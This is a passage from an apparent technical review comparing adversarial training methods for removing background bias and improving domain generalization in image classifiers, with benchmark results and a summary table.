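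Wang and colleagues gave clean training as many trials as their own methods, six or eight per dataset. The results they borrowed for other methods came from 20 trials each, which if anything favours those methods. The number of trials was fair, but MAT has more settings to choose from, which matters when test-domain images are used to make the choice.

DAT averaged 71.2% over six DomainBed datasets, compared with 70.9% for clean training and 71.8% for CORAL, an older method that aligns feature statistics across domains. But *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) points out that CORAL does not handle the correlation shift in Colored MNIST. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the other DomainBed datasets test new domains and do not target spurious correlations, so a good average is weak evidence that a network has stopped using backgrounds.

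Sharing the perturbation also gives up robustness to attack, the original purpose of adversarial training. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, Zou and Liu (2023) attacked such networks in unseen domains with perturbations of up to 4 levels. Networks trained with MAT or LDAT kept less than 1% accuracy on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. Those given ordinary adversarial training on several domains kept between 30% and 48%.

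### Subtracting the background's contribution

*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* also proposes a correction for the bias towards backgrounds that comes from training with inverse adversarial examples. The method, called DHAT, works as follows:

1. Make two versions of each image, one perturbed to fool the network and one (the inverse adversarial example) perturbed to raise its confidence.
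2. Use a heat map from a separate, cleanly trained ResNet-18 to find the pixels that matter little for the class, and treat them as background.
3. Run only the background of the high-confidence version through the network, and subtract the resulting class scores from the scores for the whole image.
4. Train the network to give the attacked image scores that match the difference. An additional loss term makes the high-confidence scores less similar to the background's scores.

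With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, DHAT reached 53.10% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 52.17% for UIAT, the inverse adversarial method that DHAT corrects. On ImageNet, DHAT reached 41.70% compared with 40.18% for UIAT, and its clean accuracy was 3.3 points higher.

The researchers also report that the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images fell from 7.92 to 3.51 points on CIFAR-10, and they treat this gap as a measure of spurious correlation. It is a poor measure, because a background that correlates with a class in both sets raises both accuracies and leaves the gap unchanged.

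DHAT uses heat maps instead of hand-drawn object masks, but if the ResNet-18 relies on a lake to recognise a bird, the heat map marks the lake as foreground and DHAT leaves it in. Masks from SAM, a general model for outlining objects, avoid this problem and raised robust accuracy to 56.38%, but they take more computation. None of the experiments used shifted data, so it is unknown whether DHAT helps when backgrounds change.

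### Unrelated images with even labels

*Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) adds training images that show none of the classes. Half of each batch comes from the normal training set and half from an unrelated one. Each unrelated image gets a label that gives every class equal probability, such as 10% for each of ten classes. The method applies adversarial attacks to both halves and minimises the loss on the first half plus α times the loss on the second. If the unrelated images contain the same undesirable patterns as the training images, the network learns not to treat these patterns as evidence for any class.

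In the linear model, the classifier starts with weight only on the fragile features. Training on unrelated images then lowers each of those weights at an average rate of (η + λ)/2, where η is the strength of the fragile pattern and λ is the size of the attack. Once a robust feature has positive weight, that weight also falls, but at the slower rate of λ/2. The setting α must therefore be large enough to suppress the fragile features without reducing the robust weights too much.

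On CIFAR-10, the method raised robust accuracy against 100 steps of PGD from 49.92% to 56.77%, but only from 48.29% to 49.98% against AutoAttack. On ten ImageNet classes, the gain against AutoAttack was larger, at 5.5 points. Even cartoon characters and fashion photographs made CIFAR-10 networks about three points more accurate against PGD, which supports the assumption that very different images share fragile patterns.

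A version without attacks helped mainly when training data were scarce. It raised clean accuracy from 65.44% to 72.49% with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and from 94.46% to 95.20% with the full set. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict which unrelated images will help.

All these test images came from the same source as the training images. The method could plausibly reduce reliance on backgrounds too. For example, training on pictures of empty lakes, labelled half waterbird and half landbird, should teach a network to ignore lakes. This has not been tested, and someone would first have to know which background is misleading.

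### Perturbations that have to look plausible

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, use only altered images that could belong to another class. They pick a random target class for each image and search for a version that is close to the original, changes few pixel values, is labelled as the target class by a classifier, and is likely under a statistical model of that class's images. They then train a new network on the altered images with the target labels, as in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment.

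Without using group labels, the method reached 76.05% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 64.97% for clean training. This is the largest gain among these methods on a realistic correlation shift, but the accuracy is still well below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached by retraining the last layer with group labels. On a second dataset, which shows big and small dogs indoors and outdoors, overall accuracy was 81.78%, slightly below the 83.13% for clean training.

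The same experiment gives some evidence that fragile patterns can be spurious. Networks trained on ordinary PGD perturbations had a worst-group accuracy of 56.58% or 61.72%, depending on the norm, both lower than with clean training. The perturbations therefore seem to carry some of the background bias, although random labels allow the leakage that Goh measured.

### What the methods need, and simpler rivals

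| **Method** | **Extra information** | **Correlation shift** | **New domains** |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT and LDAT | Domain labels | Large gain on Colored MNIST with test-domain selection, about 1 point on NICO | Between −1.1 and +2.4 points |
| DAT | Domain labels | Large gain on Colored MNIST with test-domain selection, 0.5 points on NICO | Up to 1 point |
| DHAT | Heat maps or automatic masks | Untested | Untested |
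| Unrelated images | A second image collection | Untested | Untested |
| Plausible perturbations | A statistical model of each class | 11 points on Waterbirds | Untested |

When trained on a single domain, DAT gained only 0.1 points on PACS and 1.2 on NICO. Other adversarial methods do better in that setting. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) reports 69.46% on PACS, compared with 57.80% for clean training.

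The choice of what to alter seems to matter more than the search for a worst case. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) compared several methods on paintings. Two early adversarial methods scored 38.2% and 39.0%, while RandAug, which applies random edits such as rotations and colour changes, scored 41.3%. The paper's own method, which includes an adversarial loss, scored 43.1%. Removing that loss lowered its accuracy on digits from 82.7% to 79.2%, so an adversarial loss can still help a well-designed method.

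*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) lets the adversary alter the prompts of an image generator. Accuracy on VLCS, where backgrounds and viewpoints change, rose from 63.82% to 73.37% without domain labels. Some of that gain may come from the generator's much larger training set.

Well-tuned clean training is still hard to beat. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a non-adversarial method that beat its rivals by 2 to 4 points on three DomainBed datasets when all the networks had frozen features. In one PACS test that trained the whole network, the new method scored 95.0%, clean training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. On medical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains over clean training only when the spurious correlation was extreme.

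If the background is known to be the misleading feature, one can also replace it directly. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector on 287 images with roughly marked foregrounds, then uses it to put objects on new backgrounds. In the paper's Waterbirds comparison, last-layer retraining had the second-best worst-group accuracy.
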